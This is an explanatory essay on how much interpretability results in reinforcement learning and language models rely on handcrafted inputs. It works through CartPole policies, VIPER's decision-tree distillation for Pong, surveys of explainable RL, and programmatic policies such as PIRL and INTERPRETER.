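# How much interpretability results depend on handcrafted observation spaces

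## What is an observation space, and how can it do part of the explaining?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Much of their work concerns neural networks, which learn by adjusting thousands or billions of numerical weights and come with no description of what they have learned. An observation space is the format and range of the inputs a network receives, such as images, lists of numbers or sequences of words. People choose it before training, and their choice can determine much of what a later explanation looks like. For example, if a network that plays a ball game receives the ball's coordinates as input, nobody has to find out how it locates the ball.

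Many of the clearest cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic loop, in which an agent takes in its current state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The rule it has learned for picking an action in each state is its policy. This description uses "state" for both the state of the world, which is everything that affects what happens next, and the observation, which is whatever part or picture of that state reaches the agent. *StateAct* (2026), a paper on agents that operate desktop software, writes the difference as two functions of one state *s*. A screenshot is *f*(*s*), a rendering from which the agent has to work out a value. A direct query, such as reading a cell from a workbook file, is *g*(*s*), which returns the value itself.

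The first layers of a network, called its encoder, turn the observation into an internal representation. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular input are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they change activations or weights and see whether behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that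 aims to describe the computation itself, ideally as explicitly as pseudocode. In distillation, researchers train a simpler, readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network, and then interpret that model. A finding from any of these methods transfers if it holds again under a different input format, task, prompt set or model.

### From pixels to board squares

Input formats differ in how much of the task people have solved before the network receives the input. In a pixel observation, objects span many pixels and no single number represents a task variable. A handcrafted observation contains task variables that people have already extracted. It may be object-centric, listing objects with properties such as position and speed, or symbolic, made of discrete labels such as one code per board square. Each square's code is usually "one-hot". If the square can hold a wall, a box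 or nothing, the network receives three numbers for it, a one for whatever is there and zeros for the rest. Rudin and colleagues give a more abstract symbolic example, the Blocks World puzzle, where the state is a set of statements such as "block 1 is on block 2".

Text is harder to classify. A language model receives tokens, units of text that are often words or pieces of words. Rudin and colleagues group text with images and sound as "raw" data, in which no pixel, bit or word is useful on its own, and contrast it with tables in which every column means something, such as age or number of past strokes. For interpretation, though, words are a better starting point than pixels because they are discrete and have names. Reporting that a component responds to "Paris" is more useful than reporting that it responds to the 4,311th pixel. But tokens usually don't match the task's variables one to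 one. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb depends on the subject's grammatical number. No token is reserved for that variable, so the network must infer it from "keys" and disregard "cabinet". There are exceptions, such as a small arithmetic model with one token per number. Its tokens are the task's own variables, so its input is as handcrafted as a coded board.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) gives some idea of what token names contribute. Kundu took three small language models, removed the layers that tie their internal numbers to particular characters, and asked an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to read them from the remaining weights alone. In all 15 runs, Claude's picks included the main copying head, a component that looks back to an earlier occurrence of the current character and helps repeat what followed it. When asked which language the model had learned, Claude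 answered "English" all 15 times, although two of the three models had trained on Python code and romanised Japanese. Claude could therefore recognise the form of the mechanism without token names, but not the kind of text the model had learned.

### CartPole with four numbers and with images

CartPole is a standard beginner's task in reinforcement learning. A pole stands on a cart, and at every step the agent must push the cart left or right to keep the pole up. *Cart Pole*, the Farama Foundation's official documentation page, lists four numbers in the observation: cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and pole angular velocity. Older descriptions call the last one "pole velocity at tip". In the current version, an episode lasts at most 500 steps, and the agent earns one point per step.

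With those four numbers, a complete policy can fit on one line. Kundu had Claude write the weights of a CartPole network directly, from the task's source code and with no training. Only six of its 4,610 weights were not zero, and it scored the full 500 points on average over 100 test episodes. The network computes

*s* = 1.0 × position + 1.7 × velocity + 19 × angle + 3.5 × angular velocity

and pushes right if *s* is above zero, left otherwise. Anyone can run this by hand. Suppose the cart sits still at the centre and the pole leans 0.05 radians (about three degrees) to the right. Then *s* = 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, and the cart goes right, back under the pole. If the pole is already swinging left at 0.5 radians per second, the last term adds −1.75, the total is −0.80, and the cart goes left to check the swing.

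*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolved a shorter policy that pushes right if the angle is above −0.02 and the angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes left. It also scores 500.

Part of the credit for a rule that solves CartPole belongs to the four numbers it takes as input. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) generated 10,000 networks with no hidden layer and at most ten weights each, all set at random. More than 3 percent of the networks solved an earlier, 200-step version of CartPole without any learning. Oller and colleagues concluded that the task is trivial, but it is trivial from these inputs, which already include the angle and the speeds, so a roughly sensible weighting is easy to hit by chance.

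A CartPole policy can also be given images as input. The usual recipe comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which trained networks on video games. It converts each frame to greyscale, reduces it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four frames. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that frames are stacked because a single one may not show velocity or direction. Applied to CartPole, the recipe yields 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, each the brightness of one pixel in one frame. If the cart moves slightly to the right, the same tilt of the pole appears in a different set of numbers. Because none of these inputs is the pole's angle, they can't be plugged into the one-line policy, which multiplies the angle by 19.

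Image versions of CartPole differ in what the agent receives. In *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* (2021), it receives four grey frames of 100 by 150 pixels, or 60,000 numbers. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) instead uses the difference between two frames, cropped around the cart and reduced to black and white. Cropping around the cart requires knowing where the cart is, so this "pixel" input already contains a handcrafted step. Stacking frames also doesn't restore the full state. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that in Atari games, performance changes a good deal with the number of frames an agent stacks or skips, and that most agents still choose actions from less than the full state.

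### Four ways an input can help the interpreter

CartPole's four numbers help in more than one way at once, and the kinds of help can come apart.

The obvious advantage of a handcrafted observation space is that it has fewer dimensions. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A person can do this with four inputs but not with 28,224. But fewer inputs are not always better. *Symbolic-Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an equation for CartPole's motion would need derivatives if the observation omitted velocities, and that in general the equation gets shorter as the observation includes more variables. With images, reducing the number of inputs may not help at all. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image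 classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

Lipton's second criterion, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. This rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs, so handcrafting can make a model less interpretable. Rudin and colleagues mention principal component analysis, a common way to compress data, which replaces the original variables with mixtures of all of them.

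Kundu's Atari networks illustrate how an explanation can fail when the meanings of the inputs are unknown. The networks received the 128 bytes of the game console's memory, some of which hold object coordinates. For Breakout and Pong, Claude found the bytes with the largest weights, matched them to published annotations it recalled (byte 99 is the ball's horizontal position in Breakout), and named the game in nine of ten attempts. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the heavily weighted bytes but recalled no annotation that fitted, and it failed in all five attempts. The games differ in other respects, so this isn't a clean test of names, but the format and network size were identical, and Claude didn't know what the Ms. Pac-Man bytes represented.

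Some inputs make a network easier to interpret because of their layout. Networks that play on a board often keep an internal grid. If positions in this grid match squares on the board, which is called spatial alignment, a researcher can lay the activations over the board and look at them, for example in agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Kundu notes that the study he was replicating used spatially arranged game inputs, so the places where a network's weights concentrated could be read as a picture; console memory has no such arrangement.

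Finally, an observation space can make a policy easier to explain by limiting the range of inputs it must handle. Every CartPole episode begins with all four numbers within 0.05 of zero and ends once the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, so the one-line policy only has to be right for a nearly upright pole. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a readable tree with four paths for this task. When the pole does not start upright, the tree has to be considerably larger, even though its variables still have names like "cart position", so part of the first tree's simplicity comes from the easy task rather than the readable inputs.

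Language-model researchers similarly narrow the range when they study a behaviour on prompts built from a single sentence template. Narrow examples can also hide a shortcut, a cue that predicts success in training but is not what the task is about. If the correct name comes second in every prompt, "repeat the second name" and "work out who received the gift" give identical answers, so testing on those prompts cannot distinguish them.

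### A weak and a strong hypothesis

The weak hypothesis is that simple inputs make explanation easier. A network trained on images would contain much the same mechanism as one trained on named variables, but the mechanism would come after a large encoder and take more work to find. The strong hypothesis is that the explanation would not exist without the simple inputs. The image-trained network might solve the task in a different way, or its computation might not divide into parts that correspond to anything we have a name for, in which case no short explanation of it would be true.

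In 2021, Rudin and colleagues came close to the strong form for one family of methods. They wrote that policies in the form of trees over logical relations work only in symbolic domains, and have limited practical use until someone can extract such relations from the domain. Neither hypothesis implies that simple inputs are enough to make a policy interpretable. Shahnazari and colleagues also trained a conventional neural network with over 30,000 parameters on CartPole. It reached the same 500 points, and they regard it as opaque.

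Researchers could test the strong hypothesis fairly precisely on CartPole. The formula needs an angle, and the open question is whether an agent that sees only images computes one internally and then applies something like the formula to it. Researchers could train one agent on images and another on the four numbers until they perform equally well, then probe the image-trained agent for angle and angular velocity. If they find an internal angle, they can alter it and check whether the push reverses where the formula predicts. If it does, the strong hypothesis is false for this task. Failing to find an angle would be weaker evidence, because the probe may have missed it. That evidence would be stronger if the same tools found the angle in a network built with a known angle-estimating stage. Kundu, Shahnazari and colleagues, and Oller and colleagues all worked from the four numbers, so their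 readable CartPole policies are consistent with either hypothesis.

A drop in score would not settle how much an explanation depends on the observation space. In *Reward as Observation* (2026), a policy for a Cartpole task fell from 915 points to 189, about the level of random play, when a learned estimator had to infer the state from images. The failure was in the estimator, and the policy was unchanged, so it was as easy or hard to explain as before.

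The input may also change what the agent learns to do. In *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025), simulated robots learn repeating movements. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, learned narrower, quicker movements from images than from a list of state variables, although the physics was identical. The proposed reason is that height was hard to make out in the images but was the first number on the list. For Ant, a four-legged robot, images and state variables carried similar information, and the gaits were similar. So if a mechanism is missing from an image-trained agent, researchers should first check that the agent still does what the mechanism was supposed to explain.

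## How often do interpretability results start from simplified inputs?

CartPole is a convenient example because its four inputs are the variables that matter. Counting interpretability studies by input format would show how typical it is, but the large surveys of explainable reinforcement learning sort studies by what they explain and how, so readers have to compile the count themselves.

### What the surveys count

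*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. It places 49 works in a category called "human-readable MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, formally describes a task by its states, actions, rewards, and the rules by which one state leads to another. Works in this category make at least one of these parts understandable, but that part need not be the states, so 49 is not a count of works that simplify the inputs.

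In 14 of the 49, though, only the reward is readable, which gives no information about what the agent observes. Another 16 start from a state space that Saulières classes as uninterpretable and try to make it readable. Eight of these group similar states together, and the other eight try to automate the handcrafting by converting the state, usually an image, into objects, attributes or symbols. Of the 13 works that describe the world as objects and relations, four learn to extract the objects from a raw state, again usually an image. The 49 therefore include both studies that rely on simplified inputs and studies that try to do without them.

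The survey's largest category contains 88 works with readable policies, most commonly decision trees. Saulières doesn't count the types of input they use, but the descriptions suggest how much these policies depend on good inputs. Of the 17 works that imitate a black-box agent with a tree, seven test a weighted sum of state features at each branch. Four others first replace the raw features with objects, game sprites or logical statements to make the branches understandable. Another 32 works cover saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most affected a decision. These maps apply only to agents that take images as input, so the survey contains at least 32 image-based works.

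The survey's formalism doesn't distinguish pixels from handcrafted inputs such as a pole angle. It defines a state as a set of features, each with a range of possible values, and both kinds of input fit that definition. Milani, Topin and colleagues, in a survey for *ACM Computing Surveys*, also group methods by whether they explain the importance of features, the learning process and MDP, or the policy's long-term behaviour.

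*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes interpretability, a property of a model, from explainability, which people add afterwards. The journal version divides interpretability into interpretable inputs, interpretable models of transitions and rewards, and interpretable decision-making. The division is useful because a system can have one of these without the others. For example, a short decision tree over pixels has readable decision-making but unreadable inputs.

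Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that interpretable policies "need to be defined over semantically meaningful state spaces", such as the objects in an Atari game rather than its pixels. If researchers treat readable inputs as a requirement, nearly all interpretable policies will have them, regardless of how networks trained on pixels work inside. A high count of results that start from simplified inputs would then mostly reflect what researchers set out to build.

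### Toy tasks and test environments

Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 25 studies and judged that all of them used effectively "toy" examples or deliberately small case studies. Sixteen used video games and five used simple grid worlds. They were criticizing the size of the tasks, which researchers mostly kept small because the number of combinations of states and actions grows so quickly. This doesn't mean that all 25 studies used handcrafted inputs, since an Atari agent that works from pixels counts as a toy example, as does a robot on a grid.

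The nearest thing to a census is an appendix in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), which lists the test environments of 189 studies, most published between 2017 and mid-2022. Eighteen of the studies train fully readable agents. Six of those used CartPole, six used Mountain Car (in which a car must rock its way out of a valley), and many of the others used grid worlds or simulated robots. Kimura and colleagues used TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. None of the 18 used Atari games. In the next group, whose agents have a built-in explanatory part but are not fully readable, at least 14 studies used the standard Atari collection.

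An environment's name isn't enough to determine what input the agent received. CartPole agents can be given images, and Kundu's Atari networks received console memory. Still, a few such exceptions can't explain the difference between none and at least 14.

Named inputs did not make every model in the 18 studies easy to read. One of them, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), compared decision trees with networks drawn as decision aids. The aid for its CartPole network was "exceptionally complicated", even though the network had no hidden layer.

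Researchers have since applied readable models to Atari games. *ReShap* (2026) uses decision trees and two kinds of regression to imitate agents for games including Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. Its human study included four questions about a decision tree, and its appendix lists the inputs to those questions as "Feature 2 = 6909.615" and "Feature 12 = 15111.683". A person can follow a tree's branches with such values without knowing what Feature 2 measures, so in Lipton's terms, a tree like this can be simulatable without being decomposable.

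### Twenty studies compared

The first 14 rows of the table below are the reinforcement-learning studies that appear in two surveys, one by Wells and Bednarz and one by Saulières, and whose inputs the surveys describe. Saulières drew partly on Wells and Bednarz, so appearing in both is only a rough sign of influence, and this sample stops at 2020. The last six rows come from the history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), with one row for each specific feature or mechanism it names in networks since 2014. Image inputs usually have thousands of values.

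| Study | Input | Who picked the variables | What the explanation gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah, 2017 | Named variables in CartPole (4), a delivery grid and a robot inspection task | Programmers, by labelling the code | Sentences about when the agent takes an action |
| Fukuchi and colleagues, 2017 | State features of Lunar Lander (8 in the standard version) | The simulator's designers | Announcements of what the agent will do |
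| Dethise and colleagues, 2019 | Network measurements, such as the previous bit rate | The streaming system's designers | The inputs that weigh most in a choice |
| Kazak and colleagues, 2019 | Measurements of network conditions | The systems' designers | Proof that a requirement holds, or a counterexample |
| Madumal and colleagues, 2020 | State variables in StarCraft II | Experts, who also set the causal structure | Answers to "why" and "why not" questions |
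| Lyu and colleagues, 2019 | Sensory input plus symbols | An expert, for the symbols | A plan made of named sub-tasks |
| Iyer and colleagues, 2018 | Atari screens plus a channel for each detected object | Researchers, through object templates | The objects that affected an action |
| Greydanus and colleagues, 2018 | Atari screens | Nobody | The image regions that affected an action |
| Z. Yang and colleagues, 2018 | Atari screens | Nobody | Important image regions |
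| Joo and Kim, 2019 | Atari screens | Nobody | A heat map for each action |
| J. Wang and colleagues, 2019 | Breakout screens | Nobody | Recurring patterns of movement |
| Mishra and colleagues, 2018 | Images from a navigation task | Nobody | Snapshots of influential experiences |
| Dao and colleagues, 2018 | Images from Pong and Ms. Pac-Man | Nobody | Snapshots of influential experiences |
| Pan and colleagues, 2019 | Images from driving | Nobody | Predicted objects and events |
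| Zeiler and Fergus, 2014 | Photographs | Nobody | Edge detectors, then more complex patterns |
| Karpathy and colleagues, 2015 | Text | Nobody | Neurons that track quotes, brackets or line length |
| Olsson and colleagues, 2022 | Text | Nobody | Induction heads, which copy earlier patterns |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Sentences built from templates | Researchers, for the templates | A circuit that picks the indirect object |
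| Nanda and colleagues, 2023 | Two numbers, one token each | Researchers | An algorithm for modular addition |
| Quirke and Barez, 2024 | Two numbers, one token per digit | Researchers | An algorithm for integer addition |

Ten of the 20 studies start from images or ordinary text, and seven start from variables that people picked. The other three are mixed. Two of them, by Lyu et al. and Iyer et al., added symbols or objects to sensory input, and the 2023 circuit study used template sentences to test a model trained on ordinary text. In this sample, interpretability results do not generally start from simplified inputs.

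The explanations differ, however. The seven reinforcement-learning studies that use images alone report where an agent looked, which experiences influenced it, which movements it repeated or what it expected to see. None gives a rule from which a reader could work out the agent's next action. The studies in the two arithmetic rows do give complete algorithms, but every token in their inputs is a task variable. Induction heads are the clearest counterexample, since they are a specific mechanism in models trained on ordinary text. Twenty studies are too few for a meaningful percentage, but they agree with Bekkemoen's appendix. Simplified inputs are usual where the explanation is a full, readable rule, and much less common elsewhere.

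### Expert-chosen variables in 2026

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues recommended decision trees for tabular data. For raw data such as images and text, they preferred neural networks whose internal parts correspond to separate concepts, and wrote that for such data "the definition of interpretability changes". They also remarked around that time that trees over logical relations work only in symbolic domains, though work in the five years since may have changed that.

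*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), presented at a leading machine-learning conference, still depends on people to supply the variables. It explains agents that play MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game on a 16 × 16 grid. Each square has 27 discrete features, such as unit type, team and health, so an observation contains 16 × 16 × 27 = 6,912 values. These observations are already symbolic rather than pixel-based, but Zhang and colleagues simplify them further. Experts on the game nominated "strategic features", each a count of the units of one type, such as enemy barracks, and fixed functions compute these counts from the grid.

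The method looks for cause and effect among these variables. For each pair, it fits a statistical model that predicts the change in the second variable from the current value of the first, adjusting for the rest. It then estimates how much the prediction would shift if the first variable were higher. If at least 97.5 percent of the estimates fall on the same side of zero, it draws an arrow from the first variable to the second. One arrow runs from blue barracks to blue light units, which barracks produce.

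Zhang and colleagues also tested whether such graphs could predict an agent's actions. In a reduced version of MicroRTS with 14 variables, the graphs predicted 86.0 percent of actions, compared with 80.3 percent for a decision tree. In CartPole, which has four variables, the tree predicted 94.1 percent and the graphs 91.4 percent. Eight experienced strategy game players were asked to predict what would happen next in MicroRTS. They gave eight correct answers out of eight with the graphs and four out of eight without them, but the study was too small for a statistical comparison.

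In MicroRTS, only the explanation uses the expert-chosen counts; the agent's network never received them. The same method could therefore be applied to an agent that saw pixels, if a program could count the units on its screen. But two boards with the same units in different places produce identical counts, so a graph over these variables can't explain a move that depends on where a unit stands. Zhang and colleagues say that their graphs describe the policy's behaviour and do not recover its neural computations.

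They also list the reliance on expert-specified variables as the method's first limitation. They accept it because people still have to group, prune and align concepts that programs propose automatically. Hayes and Shah acknowledged a related limit in 2017, suggesting that their approach needs a constrained set of states and actions to be effective. Even readable raw features sometimes require selection. Zhang and colleagues point to a simulated humanoid robot whose features are individually interpretable but too numerous for a person to follow.

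*CausalXRL* produces causal graphs rather than trees over logical relations, so it isn't direct evidence for the 2021 remark. It does show that at least some current methods had still not solved the underlying problem of turning a raw observation into variables a person would want to reason with. Other researchers use programs to extract objects and relations from images, which has its own drawbacks.

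### The case for simple systems, and what it assumes

Researchers have good reasons to begin with simple systems. Geneticists learned a great deal about inheritance from fruit flies, partly because flies are simple. Ideas from early neural networks have also lasted. Barez and colleagues trace the study of distributed representations (concepts spread across many units of a network) to Hinton's work in 1986. They also connect today's search for circuits in large language models with 1990s work that extracted finite-state machines (simple diagrams of states and transitions) from recurrent networks.

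Simple inputs also make it possible for an explanation to be complete and checkable. Kazak and colleagues built a tool that examines every state an agent could be in and either confirms that the agent meets a requirement or produces a case in which it fails. Wells and Bednarz noted that no one had tested whether the tool could scale. For an agent that sees images, a similar guarantee would have to cover every possible screen, and someone would first have to specify which screens show, say, a pole tilting to the left. With arithmetic, researchers also know the right answer to every problem and several ways to compute it, so they can tell when an interpretability method has gone wrong.

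Perception may also be separable from decision-making. Suppose an encoder *g* turns an image *o* into task variables *z*, and a second stage *h* turns those variables into an action:

action = *h*(*z*), where *z* = *g*(*o*)

If this describes an image-trained network, and its *h* matches that of a network trained directly on *z*, then an explanation of the simpler network also explains the image-trained network's *h*. That leaves only *g* to explain, which is a vision problem. This is the best argument that findings from handcrafted observations carry over to image-trained networks, but it depends on several assumptions.

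It assumes that the image-trained network computes *z*, or something equivalent. Training rewards the network only for its actions, so it need not represent the variables people would have chosen. In CartPole, it might track the horizontal distance between the cart and the pole's tip, which would be the angle in another form. It might also respond to visual patterns that can't be translated into the angle or any other such variable.

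The argument also assumes that everything relevant to the action passes through *z*. An image can contain other cues, such as a score display or a background that changes as the game goes on. If a network uses these cues alongside *z*, *h* leaves out part of what the network does. A handcrafted observation removes the cues, and any shortcuts they would have offered, before training begins.

Another assumption is that errors in perception leave *h* unchanged. When the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right, Kundu's CartPole policy correctly pushes the cart right. If an encoder underestimates that angle by 0.06 radians, the total becomes 19 × (0.05 − 0.06) = −0.19 and the policy pushes the cart left. A network trained on images could learn to compensate, perhaps by averaging its estimates over several frames or by reacting less sharply to small angles. Its *h* would then differ from that of a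 network that always received exact numbers.

Finally, both networks have to be doing the same task. In HalfCheetah they were not, because the simulated runner's gait changed when it learned from images.

How many of the four assumptions a study relies on depends on what it claims. One small network, with any kind of input, is enough to show that a network can learn a certain algorithm. To show that an interpretability method works, researchers need cases where they know the answer, and simple inputs are the easiest way to get them. The claim that networks trained on images solve a task the same way as networks given simple inputs depends on all four assumptions, and the evidence for it must come from networks trained on images.

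## Why do readable policies need named input variables?

A decision tree, the most common form of readable policy, applies yes-or-no tests to its inputs, and each result leads to another test or to an action. Researchers often distil a tree from a teacher, a network that already plays well. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a widely used method for doing this. VIPER's best-known tree gets a perfect score in the Atari game Pong, but it receives measurements of the ball and paddle instead of the screen.

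### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

VIPER needs a trained network and an estimate of the total reward that would follow each possible action in a given state, known as the action's Q-value. It then repeats four steps:

1. Play with the current policy and record the states it visits. The network plays in the first round, and the latest tree plays in every later one.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the network would take there, and add it to a growing dataset.
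3. Draw a training sample from the dataset, choosing a state more often if a wrong action there would cost more.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds and recorded ten plays in each.

The tree has to play for itself because its mistakes lead to states the network would never reach, and it needs to learn what to do there. The weight in step 3 is

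weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *V*(*s*) is the reward expected if the network plays as usual, and min *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward expected if it takes the worst available action first. Suppose the ball is moving away, and the two values are 10 and 9.9. The weight is 0.1, because almost any move will do. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the values are 10 and 9, the weight is 1, so VIPER samples that state ten times as often.

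How often a tree agrees with the network can be a misleading measure of how well the tree performs. Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which one policy differs from the best policy at a single step and earns nothing, while another differs at nearly every step and earns almost the full reward. In Pong, weighting mistakes by their effect on reward reduced the tree needed for a perfect score from 7,967 nodes to 769, where a node is either a question or a final action. Later work on Pong found no such advantage, possibly because it used a different kind of split and limited tree size differently.

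### What makes a split readable

Bastani and colleagues extracted their Pong state from the screen images. It consists of the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its velocity in each direction, and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). The paper calls this state "7-dimensional", although it lists eight quantities.

VIPER's decision tree for Pong takes ball and paddle measurements as input, whereas the network it imitates received only images. Both averaged the maximum score of 21. The measurements are therefore enough to play Pong perfectly, but this result doesn't show that the network computes them internally.

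A split such as "ball height above 40" is readable because it concerns the same object in every frame, and a person can easily picture the screens that pass the test. "Pixel (30, 52) brighter than 0.5" is harder to interpret because the ball, a paddle or the score could make that pixel bright, and when it is dark the ball could be almost anywhere else. In principle a tree could work out the ball's height from pixels, but it would need many splits. On an 84 by 84 screen with a one-pixel ball, the ball is above row 40 if any of 44 × 84 = 3,696 pixels is lit, so a tree that tests one pixel per split might have to check thousands of them in turn.

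Bastani and colleagues considered it reasonable to restrict inputs to symbolic variables in safety-critical systems, since most verification tasks need a model of the system written in such variables anyway. They did not train a decision tree on pixels for comparison.

A small set of inputs can also be unreadable. The Atari trees in *ReShap* split on only 16 unnamed features computed by an image-processing network. The same method's trees for the spacecraft task LunarLander split on eight physical variables, so each split is a threshold on a quantity such as position, angle or leg contact.

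### Names are not enough

Even well-named variables can be the wrong ones for expressing a simple rule. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a square grid that has exits on the left and right. The best policy goes left below the diagonal and right above it. The inputs are the agent's coordinates, *x* and *y*, and each split in a VIPER tree can test only one of them. The tree therefore approximates the diagonal with a staircase, which takes 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid and 21 on a 10 × 10 grid. MoËT first divides the space with a slanted line and then gives each side its own small tree, which takes three nodes at every grid size. An ordinary tree could do equally well with *x* + *y* as an added input.

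In CartPole, MoËT produced a policy that pushes right when a single weighted sum of the four inputs exceeds −1. Kundu's handwritten policy has the same form but different weights.

Games often depend on relations between objects. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduced INTERPRETER, which distils networks into short Python programs. For Atari games, its inputs are object coordinates that a tool called OCAtari reads from console memory. Trees that tested one coordinate at a time scored far below the networks. When the trees could also test the difference between two coordinates, such as the player's height minus the ball's, programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks in six of eight games. VIPER's Pong tree had only single-variable splits, which may be one reason it needed 769 nodes.

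INTERPRETER's Pong program is short enough to print on part of a page, and it scored 15.5. One of its tests uses the opponent's height, which is 99.9 percent correlated with the ball's, but this shortcut fails if the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. Because the variable had a name, Kohler and colleagues could spot the problem and use the ball's height instead, which prevented the drop in performance. VIPER's tree could not have learned this shortcut because its inputs did not include the opponent's paddle.

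The program for Seaquest, a submarine game, is harder to understand. One of its tests compares a shark's vertical position with a submarine's previous horizontal position. Both variables have clear names, but it is hard to say what their difference means. A person can still edit the program without understanding every test. The original agent saved at least one diver in only 18.6 percent of cases, because the game gives no reward for collecting divers. Adding two lines that make the submarine go up when it has a diver raised this to 98.5 percent.

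### Can anyone read 769 nodes?

A binary decision tree with 769 nodes has 384 questions and 385 endpoints. Tracing one decision is easy. Bastani and colleagues limited their Pong trees to a depth of 16, so no decision takes more than 16 comparisons. But understanding the whole policy means keeping track of 385 rules and how they fit together. Kohler and colleagues regard VIPER's large trees as explainable, because one can always list the rules behind an action, but not as interpretable, because a person can't carry out the policy. Vasic and colleagues suggest that people can simulate small models, for example up to depth 10, if the models also have few features.

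A policy is verifiable if a program can check whether a stated property holds over a whole range of inputs, whether or not a person understands the policy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) treats verifiability separately from Lipton's simulatability and decomposability, which depend on a tree's size and inputs.

Bastani and colleagues verified only a limited property of the 769-node tree. For five random game states, they calculated how far all the inputs could change before the tree might choose a different action. Each calculation took under 2.9 seconds. A standard tool for checking neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The researchers could not prove that the tree always wins, because they had no model of how Atari Pong behaves.

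The VIPER paper includes a model of a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. Five numbers describe the game's state: the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the paddle's position. VIPER produced a decision tree with 31 nodes, 15 of which are questions, and it survived the full 250 steps in every test game. A verifier then found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

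The researchers examined this case and found a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action. They corrected it by adding a question at the top of the tree. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also worked. After either change, the verifier proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The 31-node tree was both readable and verifiable. The verifier found the fault, and the tree's readability helped with the repair. The 769-node tree can be traced one decision at a time and checked for some properties, but I would not call it readable as a whole.

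Verification also depends on named variables, because the condition being checked is written in terms of them. In toy Pong, for example, the player loses when the ball's height is zero and its horizontal position is outside the paddle.

### Programs that people have partly written

Some researchers put human knowledge into the form of the policy as well as its inputs. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali et al., 2018) introduced PIRL, in which a policy is a short program and a person supplies a "sketch" of it, a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider.

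The main test was TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The sketch required the program to switch between PID controllers, a standard type in engineering. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and responds to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the reading is changing. The search had to find the sensors, the numerical constants and the conditions for switching.

The search starts with a neural network that can already drive. It generates programs that fit the sketch, tunes their constants to imitate the network, and keeps the one that drives best. It then tries programs with a similar structure, adding situations the current program encounters, and stops when the reward no longer improves.

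The resulting acceleration policy used only two of the 29 sensors, the car's position on the track and its engine speed. The target engine speed is 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly in the centre of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. On the harder track, Aalborg, the full program took 2 minutes 39 seconds per lap, compared with 1 minute 50 seconds for the network.

People supplied the named sensors and a sketch that set out much of the program's structure. Without the sketch, 12 hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap. Verma and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only symbolic inputs and that perceptual inputs "may raise additional algorithmic challenges".

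They also reported that their programs could drive on four unseen tracks where the networks crashed. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) found another explanation for the difference, which is that the programs drove more slowly. When the researchers gave networks a reward that encouraged caution, many never learned to finish the training track, but most of those that did also finished the unseen ones.

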